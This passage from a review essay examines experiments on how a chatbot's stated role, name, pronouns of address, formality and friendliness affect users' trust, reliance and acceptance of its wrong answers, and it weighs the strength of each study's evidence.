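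In these experiments a narrator assigned the role, but a chatbot can also claim it in conversation. In *CompanionSim* (2026), when a chatbot claimed a relationship with the user, American participants liked it less and found it less human-like. They also had less affective trust (feeling emotionally safe with it) and less cognitive trust (believing it competent and reliable). But cognitive trust also fell when the chatbot reminded people that it was an AI or made claims about its own reasoning, so people may dislike hearing a chatbot talk about itself in general.

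### High and low expectations

An AI's stated role also shapes how competent people expect it to be. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a travel-booking chatbot. Five hired customer-service workers secretly typed its replies, and they were not told how the experiment had described the bot to each participant. The description compared it to a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". Pilot raters had judged the first two incompetent and the last two competent. They had also judged the toddler warmer than the teenager, and the professional warmer than the executive.

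Before the chat, the 140 participants expected the competent-sounding bots to be more usable than those described as a toddler or teenager (3.10 out of 5 against 2.41). Afterwards, they rated the toddler and teenager bots as more usable (4.02 against 3.58) and were more willing to keep using them (4.25 against 3.42). The hidden workers did the same job in every condition, so Khadpe and colleagues attribute the reversal to the contrast between the service people got and the service they had expected. In a second study with about 115 people and a finer range of descriptions, the toddler bot got nearly all the benefit.

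People were more willing to cooperate with the warm-sounding bots after using them, so warmth did not produce the same reversal. Their conversations with these bots also had more words (an average of 101, compared with 82) and lasted about four minutes longer.

Describing an assistant modestly, for example as a toddler, pleases the people who use it but puts off those who haven't tried it yet, which is a reason not to market it that way. When Khadpe and colleagues asked 80 other people which bots they would try, the competent-sounding ones scored 2.95 and the incompetent-sounding ones 1.50.

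The hidden workers were also good at their job, so the bot always exceeded low expectations. If a bot described as a toddler booked the wrong flight, it might confirm those expectations instead. Willingness to use a service again is also different from trust in what it says, since a pleasantly surprised customer may come back and still check the departure time. Khadpe and colleagues left the effect on trustworthiness to future research.

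Their result helps explain why, in the companion experiments, a video that changed people's beliefs about AI hardly changed their use of it. First impressions may not last once people see the AI's answers. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants rated the AI's mental capacities only after working with Theta. Among those who had watched the companion video, ratings of cognitive capacities were 5.41 after the task, compared with 5.83 among those who hadn't yet done it. Ratings were similarly lower after the task among those who had watched the tool video. However, Theta was unusually unreliable, and a better system might not have changed people's first impressions.

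### Names

Very few experiments vary an AI's name and nothing else. Liu, Xu and Yao (2023) did so in *Can you tell me about yourself?*, in which 299 people read a sample conversation with a chatbot called Sam, Assistant No.1 or Chatbot. They then rated how willing they would be to give it 20 kinds of personal information. The name made no difference to their willingness or to how human the chatbot seemed.

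The manipulation was weak. Another 82 people had failed an attention check that asked them to recall the name, so many readers evidently hadn't noticed it. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure trust or reliance, and a person might refuse to give Sam a home address but still believe what Sam says about Toronto.

In this experiment, people were more willing to disclose information to a chatbot that offered health advice (6.49 out of 10) than to one that offered companionship (5.91). The difference may have little to do with trust, because a health adviser has an obvious use for someone's height and weight.

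Other studies changed the name along with other features. Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, gave a charity's chatbot the name Benji, a robot avatar and a short backstory about working in animal rescue. The 76 student participants were no more willing to donate to Benji than to a nameless bot, and the name and backstory led to more negative attitudes. But more than 80% of participants offered the whole $10 available, which left almost no room for an increase. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues called their human-like chatbot Alex in English, but they also gave it emojis, an informal tone and variable response times. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a 22-person experiment in which "Sam" was presented as a human research assistant and "Chatbot D12" as a machine, so the difference in disclosure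 may have nothing to do with the names. The separate effect of a name on trust is therefore unknown.

In an experiment that Wiles and colleagues published in July 2026, managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, only the stated author differed between groups: an unnamed AI tool, an AI employee called Alex-3, or a human colleague. SUCCESS magazine reports that 1,261 managers took part, that the researchers counted 813 responses as reliable, and that the differences across the full sample were small.

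Among managers whose companies already treat AI as a member of staff, though, those reviewing Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensively than those reviewing the tool's work, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*. Alex-3's reviewers also relied more on other people to review the documents and shifted responsibility for errors towards the AI. One manager said that when an AI agent at work called Kevin makes a mistake, people ask why Kevin made it.

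This is evidence that people checked less when there were real errors to find, as critics fear. But it comes from a subgroup, and companies that put AI on the organisation chart may differ from others in many ways. The name and role also changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The name alone probably didn't make managers less careful, because they checked work most carefully when it came from a human colleague called Alex. The idea of an AI employee, which has a job and perhaps someone else to supervise it, seems a better explanation.

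### Impressions, beliefs and behaviour

Most of the effects in these experiments are on people's impressions. The companion video changed the kind of mind people attributed to language models, Kai made people feel closer to a chatbot, and the toddler description changed how usable a service seemed. The German article result concerns trust, but in a chatbot that readers had never used.

Only Cohn and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of individual answers after changing the pronoun. Those ratings come closer to measuring reliance, but everyone saw the same answers, and the researchers did not vary whether those answers were correct. A higher accuracy rating for an answer about medication could therefore mean that people were gullible or that they correctly judged a good answer.

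The donations to Benji and the longer chats with warm-sounding travel bots are behaviour, but they don't show whether anyone believed something false. The Theta and Alex-3 experiments provide the best evidence on false beliefs, because both gave people errors to accept or catch. Both changed the AI's role, but neither isolated the effect of an "I" or a name. Neither found a large effect across all its participants.

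The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because the rate at which the companion group followed Theta has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. It can't rule out a one-point rise, which would matter to a company with a billion users. But the result does make it unlikely that calling an AI a companion greatly increases how often people follow it, at least in a short session of factual questions where nobody has had time to become attached to it.

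## How the AI addresses the user: formality, pronouns and names

In many languages an assistant cannot address its user neutrally. A French health chatbot can ask about someone's symptoms in two ways:

- Formal: "Pouvez-vous me décrire vos symptômes ?"
- Familiar: "Peux-tu me décrire tes symptômes ?"

In French, the question "Can you describe your symptoms to me?" can use the formal *vous* or the familiar *tu* for "you", and the verb and the word for "your" change to match. A patient would expect *vous* from a doctor and *tu* from a sister. German speakers choose similarly between *Sie* and *du*. Modern English has only "you", so English speakers show how formal they are being through titles, first names, contractions and slang.

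The choice of how formally to address someone comes up in most of the 51 languages in *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022), a collection of requests to voice assistants. Of these languages, 21 have one formal and one familiar "you", and another eight have more than two levels. In seven more, polite speakers leave the pronoun out.

### Power and solidarity

The psychologist Roger Brown and the literary scholar Albert Gilman gave the classic account of these pronouns in *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960). They called the familiar form T and the formal one V, after the Latin *tu* and *vos*, and argued that power and solidarity govern the choice between them. Power makes the choice unequal, so a master says T to a servant and gets V back. Friends call each other T and strangers call each other V because solidarity, or closeness, makes the choice mutual. By their account,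 power dominated in Europe for centuries before solidarity largely replaced it. Power still affects who may suggest moving to T, usually the older or more senior person.

The same pronoun can mean different things, and people work out which meaning applies from the relationship. A judge who says *tu* to a prisoner is talking down to him, while a cellmate who says it is being friendly. The formal pronoun (V) can likewise be respectful or cold.

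An AI's relationship with its user is hard to define. It takes orders like a servant, but it may have more medical knowledge than the user, and it may belong to the user's insurer. After six months of daily use it is hardly a stranger, but if it uses the familiar *tu*, a company chose that form without the user's agreement. One user might find it friendly and another presumptuous.

A third user might feel pressured. "Tu peux m'envoyer ton dossier médical ?" ("Can you send me your medical records?") sounds like a request from a friend, which is awkward to refuse. The formal version could also pressure the user by sounding like an official demand. This is a conjecture based on how people treat each other, and it may not hold for chatbots.

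### *Tu* and *vous*, *du* and *Sie*

Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim (2022), in *The Terms of "You(s)"*, tested formal and familiar pronouns. In September 2019 they recruited 284 people in Switzerland aged 18 to 84, of whom 136 spoke French and 148 spoke German. Each person went through the start of a conversation with Mia, a prototype health chatbot from a Swiss insurer, by choosing replies from buttons. Mia used the formal pronoun with some people and the familiar one with others, and nothing else differed. The conversation covered only Mia's introduction, not the medical service.

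Participants then rated Mia on eleven measures:

- how human Mia seemed, and how enjoyable the chat was
- trust, willingness to cooperate, and two measures of privacy
- ease of use, usefulness and satisfaction
- how much they would use Mia, and how likely they were to recommend it.

The trust score combined three statements: "I would rely on Mia", "I would trust Mia" and "Mia is honest".

Ollier and colleagues also asked which pronoun people would prefer, on a scale from 1 (familiar) to 11 (formal). French speakers averaged 7.2 and German speakers 4.7. The researchers found no significant overall effect of the pronoun on ratings of Mia. They had expected each group to rate Mia more highly when it used the form that group preferred, but they found no significant benefit from matching the pronoun to the language.

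They did find a more complicated pattern involving language, age and gender together. The table gives the change in trust, on a seven-point scale, for each extra ten years of a participant's age.

| | Familiar pronoun | Formal pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking women | −0.36 | +0.37 |
| French-speaking men | +0.03 | −0.27 |
| German-speaking women | −0.27 | +0.14 |
| German-speaking men | −0.48 | −0.04 |

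Among German speakers, trust in Mia fell with age when it used *du*, especially among men. At that rate, a man of 65 would trust it about 1.9 points less than a man of 25. When Mia used *Sie*, age made little difference. This is plausible because linguists had already found that older German speakers can take an uninvited *du* as a provocation.

Among French speakers, older women and younger men gave higher ratings to *vous*, while younger women and older men gave higher ratings to *tu*. However, French speakers in general said they preferred *vous*, and that preference didn't vary significantly with age or gender. Ollier and colleagues explain this mismatch as "hypothetical bias", meaning that people's stated preferences differ from how they respond in practice.

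Chance is another possible explanation. The study divided people into eight groups of about 35, and each number in the table is the slope of a line fitted to one group. The researchers compared the slopes for trust in pairs and found only one significant difference, between French-speaking women addressed as *vous* and German-speaking men addressed as *du*. Those groups differ in language and gender as well as pronoun. The pronoun alone had its clearest effect on French-speaking women's willingness to recommend Mia, which rose with age among those addressed as *vous* and fell with age among those addressed as *tu*.

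Nine of the eleven measures showed the same general pattern, but this is closer to one finding than nine independent ones because most of the measures overlapped heavily. For example, people who trusted Mia also tended to recommend it (the correlation was 0.84).

Ollier and colleagues suggest that chatbots could ask for users' age and gender early on and adapt their language accordingly. Developers should not rely on the French pattern until someone has repeated the experiment. Asking users which pronoun they want is simpler and less likely to offend, though if the researchers are right about hypothetical bias, users won't always respond best to the pronoun they choose.

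### Formality in English

English speakers judge formality by the whole sentence. In *Chatbots language design*, Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021) took answers that human tourist assistants had written about Flagstaff, Arizona, and rewrote them with the grammar of everyday conversation. For example, "There are always a lot of great options" became "we always have places you can visit", which refers to both the speaker and the user. They then asked 178 Americans to choose between the two versions of each answer, judging appropriateness on some questions and credibility or experience on others.

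The grammar of the answers predicted these choices better than differences between participants or between the original writers. This held for choices about credibility, which Chaves and colleagues defined as confidence that the information was accurate. But the rewriting added "you" together with "I", contractions and extra verbs, so the experiment is better evidence about register (the style of language that suits a situation) than about "you". The rewriting also sometimes changed the meaning. In an answer about hiking, "it's still lovely" became "It's cool", which a reader could take as a remark about temperature.

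The right register may also depend on who is speaking. Earlier research on human-written messages found that customers accept informality from a brand they know but consider it inappropriate from one they don't. Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk (2020), in *Too Informal?*, tested whether this applies to chatbots. They had 122 people (average age 26) carry out customer-service tasks with a furniture shop's chatbot. The shop was either a well-known brand or an invented one called Interiordreams.com. The informal bot used emoticons, capital letters and words like "woohoo", and the formal bot did not.

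Informality raised people's sense that they were dealing with a human by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and people who felt this also rated the brand and the conversation more highly. But informality did not significantly improve either rating overall. Something else about the style cancelled the gain, as with Kai, the human-like bot in the German experiment.

Whether people knew the brand made no significant difference, and Liebrecht and colleagues suggest that customers don't assign different social roles to chatbots. That conclusion is bold for a study with only about 30 people in each condition. Their estimates imply that informality lowered ratings of appropriateness by about 0.55 points for the unknown shop and 0.08 points for the known one. This matches the pattern in the earlier research, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm or rule it out.

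### Formality and health information

Cox and Ooi (2022), in *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?*, studied what happens when a chatbot asks for sensitive information. They measured formality with a formula from linguistics, in which each term is the frequency of a type of word:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

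English phone conversations score about 36 for formality and informational writing about 61. Cox's thesis, *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), gives the results in detail.

In the first experiment, 187 Americans looked at a screenshot of a life-insurance chatbot and imagined being the customer. The bot asked for their income, credit score or medical history. When it asked for medical history, people rated the formal version more competent than the casual one (5.40 against 4.56 out of 7) and its tone more appropriate (5.72 against 4.26). But they were no more willing to share their medical history (3.48 against 3.51). When the bot asked for income or a credit score, its style made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

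In the second experiment, 156 people chatted about flossing with either a casual or a formal bot. They found the casual bot warmer, but the two equally competent. Among the 112 who didn't floss daily, those who talked to the formal bot gave more useful answers. They were more likely to describe a specific obstacle or a practical plan, such as setting an alarm, although their two written answers together averaged about 20 words with either bot.

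This is a change in behaviour, which is rare in this research, but social formality may not be the cause. The formula gives higher scores to text with more nouns and fewer pronouns, so the formal bot's language was also more specific. Cox and Ooi suggest that people may have copied it. We also can't tell from better answers about flossing whether people would believe bad advice from the bot.

Formality doesn't always increase trust in health applications. *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025) studied stress-management messages that a language model wrote to fit people's calendars. Participants found the messages too formal and obviously machine-written, which lowered their trust in the system and their willingness to disclose things to it. Perhaps people expect an insurer to sound official, but someone who helps them with stress to sound more like a friend.

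### The user's own name

In English, using someone's first name conveys some of the familiarity of *tu*. Ollier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people found an artificial agent more polite and thoughtful when it used their first name, although the experimenters did not report the size of the effect.

Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty (2021) built a Hindi voice bot that answered questions about farming, described in *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems for new users*. They tested four versions with people in India who had little or no experience with technology. The two most personal versions, Raju and Rani, had cartoon faces, greeted users at length and called them by their preferred names. Users ranked these two highest and said the greetings and faces made the bot seem more human and trustworthy.

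This is very weak evidence about names, because there were only five users and the version with a name also had a face and a longer greeting. In their ratings of individual conversations, users gave the bot a low trust rating whenever it failed to understand a question, whichever version they were talking to.

In April 2025 some ChatGPT users complained that it had started calling them by name, although they had never told it their names. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) quoted a developer who called this "insanely creepy" and another user who said that it felt like "a weird invasion of privacy". A third user had seen remarks such as "Daniel is working through XYZ" when ChatGPT was the one doing the work. The cause was unclear, but some users blamed an update from the previous week that let ChatGPT draw on past conversations.

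These complaints came from a few social-media posts, and people who liked hearing their names had little reason to complain. Still, the reaction is understandable. Your name is a sign of familiarity when a friend uses it, but when a stranger does, you wonder how they got it. It can also feel like pressure, as when a salesman repeats it in every sentence.

Another experiment in Cox's thesis also found mixed reactions. In it, 169 people talked to a chatbot about flossing once a week for three weeks. When the bot referred to what they had told it the week before, they found it more intelligent and engaging but also felt it violated their privacy more. A single trust score could hide both effects, because a person may find an assistant more capable while worrying more about what it knows.

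### Honorifics and newer models

Most of these experiments predate current models, and many used scripted bots that could not adapt to the user. They mainly measured ratings, and none counted how often people accepted wrong answers. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) used a more suitable method. It recorded whether people accepted suggestions from a language model that either used their sociolect (the way a particular social group speaks) or did not. The same test could be run with *du* and *Sie*, with some wrong suggestions included.

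Newer research on forms of address mostly examines what models write, not how users respond. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), language models tend to write formally by default, with longer words and more Latin-derived vocabulary. Models also adjust to the user's status. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), they favoured "dear" in replies to graduate students and "regards" in replies to staff, faculty and alumni. The researchers interpret this as a sophisticated strategy for balancing respect and distance, but the models may simply have learned the conventions of university email.

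Choosing how to address the user is harder in Korean and Japanese, because politeness affects verbs and vocabulary as well as pronouns. Korean has six levels of speech towards a listener, two of which are falling out of use, according to *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026). *Who Is Missing?* (2022) gives three ways to ask "Have you had lunch?", each with a different word for the meal. A close friend might ask "Bap meogeosseo?", while "Siksa hasyeotseumnikka?" is respectful and "Jinji deusyeotseumnikka?" more respectful still. Koreans choose between these forms largely by age, which is awkward for an AI, since it has no age and often doesn't know the user's.

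Developers can't always rely on a language model to check whether an assistant's replies are suitably polite. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, used language models to judge whether replies had the right level of Korean politeness. The models often confused two similar polite forms, and their agreement with human judges was 0.69. Adding a simple program that checks word endings raised agreement to 0.94.

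*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) introduces a Japanese test in which a model must complete a sentence politely, for instance when a junior employee addresses a client's senior manager. The wrong options mean the same thing but have the wrong level of politeness. Such a test assumes that each situation has one appropriate level, which may not be true of conversations with an AI. In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), Japanese respondents used various levels of politeness in imagined conversations with a voice assistant, and a fifth of them switched levels, some mid-conversation.

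An assistant's level of formality may also affect its accuracy. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in Indonesian languages, found that every model handled casual Javanese better than formal Javanese on every task, probably because casual Javanese is more common in training data. This gap was not consistent in Sundanese or Madurese. An assistant that speaks formal Javanese to show respect might therefore make more mistakes while sounding more competent to users.

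## Whether friendliness makes people accept wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested most directly whether friendliness makes people believe an AI's errors. They delivered the same errors warmly to some people and plainly to others, then recorded what each group did. Other researchers measured related behavior, such as people's willingness to bet on an answer they couldn't see or to entrust money to a chatbot, and mostly found smaller effects or none.

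### A quiz with wrong answers

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, with the wrong ones assigned to questions at random. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

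Participants also got either a neutral or a warm chatbot at random. The warm answers were rewritten from the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer began "Amazing question!", contained emojis and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or consult another AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' own accounts of how carefully they had checked.

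People agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues express the difference in odds, which roughly doubled (p = 0.030). The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose by a factor of 1.9, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Putting average values for everything else into their equations gives these approximate rates:

| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
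|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right answer | 73% | 84% |
| Agrees with a wrong answer | 34% | 51% |

The two effects are almost the same size in odds. One fell just below the threshold for significance and the other just above it, but that isn't evidence that they differ. The results therefore give little support to Yazan and colleagues' emphasis on the second row and their suggestion that warmth matters most when people are uncertain. The warm chatbot seems to have made people more agreeable in general. In signal detection terms, they became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers (c went from −0.11 to −0.52), while their ability to tell the two apart barely changed (d′ went from about 1.03 to 0.97).

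Despite this, warmth did not significantly change how many questions people got right. This is partly because agreeing more also gained them some right answers, and partly because each question had four options, with wrong ones that the researchers had designed to be tempting. People who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer therefore often picked another wrong one. When the chatbot was wrong, the same equations give a 17% chance of answering correctly with the neutral version and 13% with the warm one. Most of the extra wrong answers that people accepted from the warm chatbot replaced wrong answers they would have given anyway. That might not be true outside a quiz, where someone who doubts an AI's advice about a rash can go to a doctor.

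Whether greater agreement does harm also depends on how often the AI is right. This chatbot was wrong half the time. If the rates in the table held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the warm style would lead people to accept about ten more right answers and about two more wrong ones out of every hundred answers. Many users would be better off, unless accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one. This assumes that making the AI warmer doesn't make it less accurate.

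### Whether people checked less

Yazan and colleagues found that warmth did not significantly affect whether people questioned the chatbot further, opened another AI tool or visited other websites. Checking was largely habitual. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these websites.

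People's checking habits varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed an effect of warmth. The margin of error for the odds of visiting an ordinary website runs from a 90% fall to a threefold rise. The result therefore doesn't show that people check a friendly chatbot's answers as often as a neutral one's.

Checking may not have protected them much anyway. People who visited more websites were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results. Someone who searched for the mirror question, for example, could easily have found a page naming elephants. Yazan and colleagues think many participants found conflicting sources, and the chatbot's warmth then swayed them towards its answer.

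The researchers call this influence subconscious, partly because only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked how they decided whether to trust it. This is weak evidence because people leave many things out of a short written answer. Four of the seven counted the manner against the chatbot. One complained that it was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

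The main result is also fragile. It was the only significant one among eight main tests of warmth, and if those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one about a third of the time. The analysis also adjusted for people's trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. The researchers measured both after people had encountered the warm or neutral version, so if warmth changed either, the adjustment would distort the estimate of warmth's effect.

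However, the difference in style was mild. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so even the neutral version seemed fairly friendly to them. A cold chatbot might have produced a larger contrast.

### Betting on an answer nobody can see

Zhou and colleagues built a trivia game for REL-A.I. in which players decide whether to rely on an AI's answer without seeing it. They read a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and the start of the AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…". Players who rely on the AI gain points if it is right and lose points if it is wrong, while those who choose to look up the answer later score nothing. Because the answer stays hidden, players can't compare it with what they already know and have to judge by the wording.

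Fifty people played a game with two AIs. The AIs gave identical replies, except that one opened half of its replies with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised average ratings of warmth by 33.21% and of competence by 8.13%. They raised reliance by only 1.68%, or at most one more bet on the AI in every sixty.

Warmth and reliance were only loosely connected across individual greetings. "I'm happy to help!" and "I'm here to help" both made the AI seem much warmer, but the first raised reliance by 2.87% and the second by 0.13%. A stiffer offer of assistance made the AI seem less human but still raised reliance by 1.73%.

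The paper's abstract reports that people rely 30% more on AIs they perceive as more competent. This much larger figure is easy to mistake for the effect of friendliness. Zhou and colleagues grouped players by how their impression of the greeting AI differed from their impression of the plain one, then compared reliance between the groups. The result is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign players' impressions of the AI. Players also rated the AIs after the game, so someone who had relied on an AI a lot might have called it competent partly for that reason.

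Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between perceived competence and reliance, but they calculated it from group averages, which hide most of the variation between people. In their more detailed analysis, perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance and perceived warmth explained 7%.

How certain the AI sounded had a far greater effect than whether it greeted people. In another experiment, with 50 people and questions from five subjects, participants relied on the AI between 83% and 90% of the time when it used confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's…", but only between 6% and 15% of the time when it used hesitant ones such as "It could be…". Developers would therefore do more to address the problem by removing unjustified confidence than by removing greetings.

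The 1.68% is still a real experimental effect, but the game can't show whether it would do harm. Players never saw the answers, so they couldn't notice a bad one, and the extra bets could have been on right or wrong answers. The scores also didn't affect players' pay.

### Friendly advisers and bad advice

Competence also raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues. Another 57 participants talked to chatbots that varied in empathy instead. They trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it showed more understanding of what they were feeling. When it appeared to share the feeling, it seemed more human, but there was no detectable gain in trust. People also found chatbots more human-like and felt closer to them when discussing relationships or healthy living than when discussing biology or history, but they didn't trust them more.

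In these results, users trusted competence and largely ignored charm, but people can only respond to competence they can see. The least competent chatbot was obviously poor, and people rated its competence about three points lower than that of the best one. But the quiz chatbot's answer "Asian elephants" looked no less competent than "bottlenose dolphins". Friendliness may matter more when users can't judge the quality of what they are told.

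Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied a task of this kind. Each participant played an investor, for example a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. An AI adviser asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed the shares of four companies, one at a time. The participant ranked the shares, and the researchers measured how closely the ranking matched a financial expert's, using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

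Takayanagi and colleagues compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one, using data from 31 people. People's rankings agreed less with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted adviser (0.12 against 0.26), yet they were more willing to use it (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7). The researchers conclude that people preferred the extroverted adviser and trusted it more emotionally even though its advice was worse.

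The evidence on trust is weaker than this suggests. Across all participants, emotional trust (feeling content to rely on the adviser) was almost the same for both advisers (5.15 and 5.04). The extroverted adviser scored significantly higher only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71). Even those participants did not think it knew more about the shares.

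It is also uncertain whether the advice was worse. With only four shares to rank, someone guessing at random would often get a correlation of 0.4 or more in either direction. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.14 between two advisers, even averaged over about 30 people. The extroverted adviser's instructions were also to be less conscientious as well as more outgoing, so if its advice was worse, carelessness may have been the reason.

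The other half of the study supports the idea that people couldn't judge the advice. In it, 29 people compared an adviser that used their preferences with one that ignored them. The first helped them more, especially when it had understood their preferences correctly. In those cases, their rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with the expert's, compared with 0.11 for the adviser that ignored their preferences. But participants gave both advisers the same average score for knowledge of the shares, 5.69 out of 7. Neither adviser was meant to be friendlier, so this comparison shows only that users may miss differences in quality, which would allow charm to influence them.

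### When the friendly chatbot is right, and when nobody is

A friendly tone can also help people follow good directions. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 Americans use a chatbot called NAVI to find an embassy on a map of an unfamiliar city. NAVI gave everyone the same correct route, in either a friendly style or a direct one. In the friendly group, 76% found the embassy, compared with 62% in the direct group.

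The friendly NAVI also repeated instructions when people seemed confused, so some of the benefit may have come from clearer help. The 158 people who received plain written instructions and no chatbot did best. Friendliness evidently isn't necessary for following directions, though it may offset some of the difficulty of getting them from a chatbot. NAVI never gave wrong directions, so the study did not test whether people would have followed wrong directions from the friendly version.

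Another experiment by the team that ran the quiz suggests the opposite. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about Harborview, an invented city considering a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and said how confident they were in the experts. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again.

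The assistant had the same counterarguments in every version. It was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and it either did or didn't explain things in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies. The plain version, with neither warmth nor personal explanations, was the most persuasive, meaning it reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, and so did personal explanations alone. Combining them restored its persuasiveness but didn't make it more persuasive than the plain version.

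None of this detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, most participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert, even when the AI isn't trying to charm them. They may be right, but everyone heard from the AI last and the experts couldn't reply, so a human critic with the same arguments might have changed as many decisions.

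Perhaps warmth backfired because praise and emojis look like salesmanship when they come from someone trying to change your mind. The quiz chatbot had no obvious reason to want people to choose elephants. But if so, a warm assistant that also brought up someone's hobbies should have seemed even more manipulative, and it did better than one that was only warm.

The flood experiment also had no right answer, because the researchers wrote both the experts' case and the assistant's as opinions. So it tests whether friendliness makes an AI more persuasive, but can't show whether it makes people accept more wrong answers.

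### Entrusting money to a chatbot

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, two experiments with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to the same chatbot. Only the second compared different designs, with 2,400 people in six of those countries.

The researchers varied two groups of features. The first was a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and replies that varied in speed and length, and the second was warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. People rated the chatbot with both groups 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale than the one with neither, and they sent it more messages, but they did not entrust more money to it.

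The researchers measured trust with a standard economics game. Each participant received 100 points, worth a small amount of real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. For example, if a participant sends 60 points, the chatbot receives 180. The participant ends up with 130 points if the chatbot returns 90, and 40 if it returns nothing. The participant gains by sending points only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives.

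People sent practically identical amounts to the most and least human-like chatbots (the difference was 0.002 standard deviations). The sample was large enough for a test that ruled out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size researchers conventionally call small. A non-significant difference alone would not have shown this.

The game measures whether people will take a risk that depends on the chatbot's goodwill. One theory holds that people judge each other's warmth to find out whether they mean well. It predicts that a friendly manner should help here, so the null result is surprising. One explanation is that the researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, which gave them good reason to be careful with their money however friendly it was.

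Goodwill is also different from accuracy. The chatbot doesn't give any answers in the game, so the game can't show how many wrong answers people would accept.

The small talk before the game gave people little basis for judgment either. If a chatbot agrees that noodles are delicious, nobody has to check, and nobody is harmed if it is wrong. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together can't judge the answer from experience, could end up in hospital if it is wrong, and may badly want to hear that everything is fine. A reassuring tone might persuade them not to ring a pharmacist, or the danger might make them check more carefully than usual, and we can't tell from small talk which is more likely.

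### Brazil and Japan

The averages may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised trust ratings and made people more eager to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with the name, emoji and informal tone but not the extra warmth lowered all three. These differences in trust came from questionnaires, not from how much money people sent.

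Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may notice inauthenticity more readily because they are familiar with human-like machines. Another possible cause is the informal tone, since a stranger who uses the wrong level of politeness in Japanese can easily give offence.

Both explanations may be premature. Each version had only about 100 people per country, enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also made 108 estimates, covering three designs, six outcomes and six countries. About five of these would reach significance by chance even if the designs had no effect anywhere. It is somewhat reassuring that several outcomes changed together in Brazil, but people who like a chatbot tend to rate it favourably on every question.

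A company would do better to test its own product in each country, with some wrong answers included in the test, than to assume from this that Brazilians are easily charmed or that the Japanese dislike friendly machines.

### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent disagreement between the experiments arises because they measured different things. Friendliness clearly affects how people feel about an AI. It made chatbots seem warmer or more human, and in some experiments people talked to them more or were more eager to use them. Its effects on what people do with the answers are smaller and less consistent.

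The effect of friendliness also depends on what other information people have. In the REL-A.I. game, the AI's stated confidence was a much stronger cue than a greeting. In the flood experiment, people had arguments on both sides to consider. Quiz participants often had two or three plausible answers and no good way to choose between them, and a small influence can decide the answer when people are that unsure. This would explain why the quiz showed the clearest effect on acceptance, although the researchers didn't test it by comparing easy questions with hard ones.

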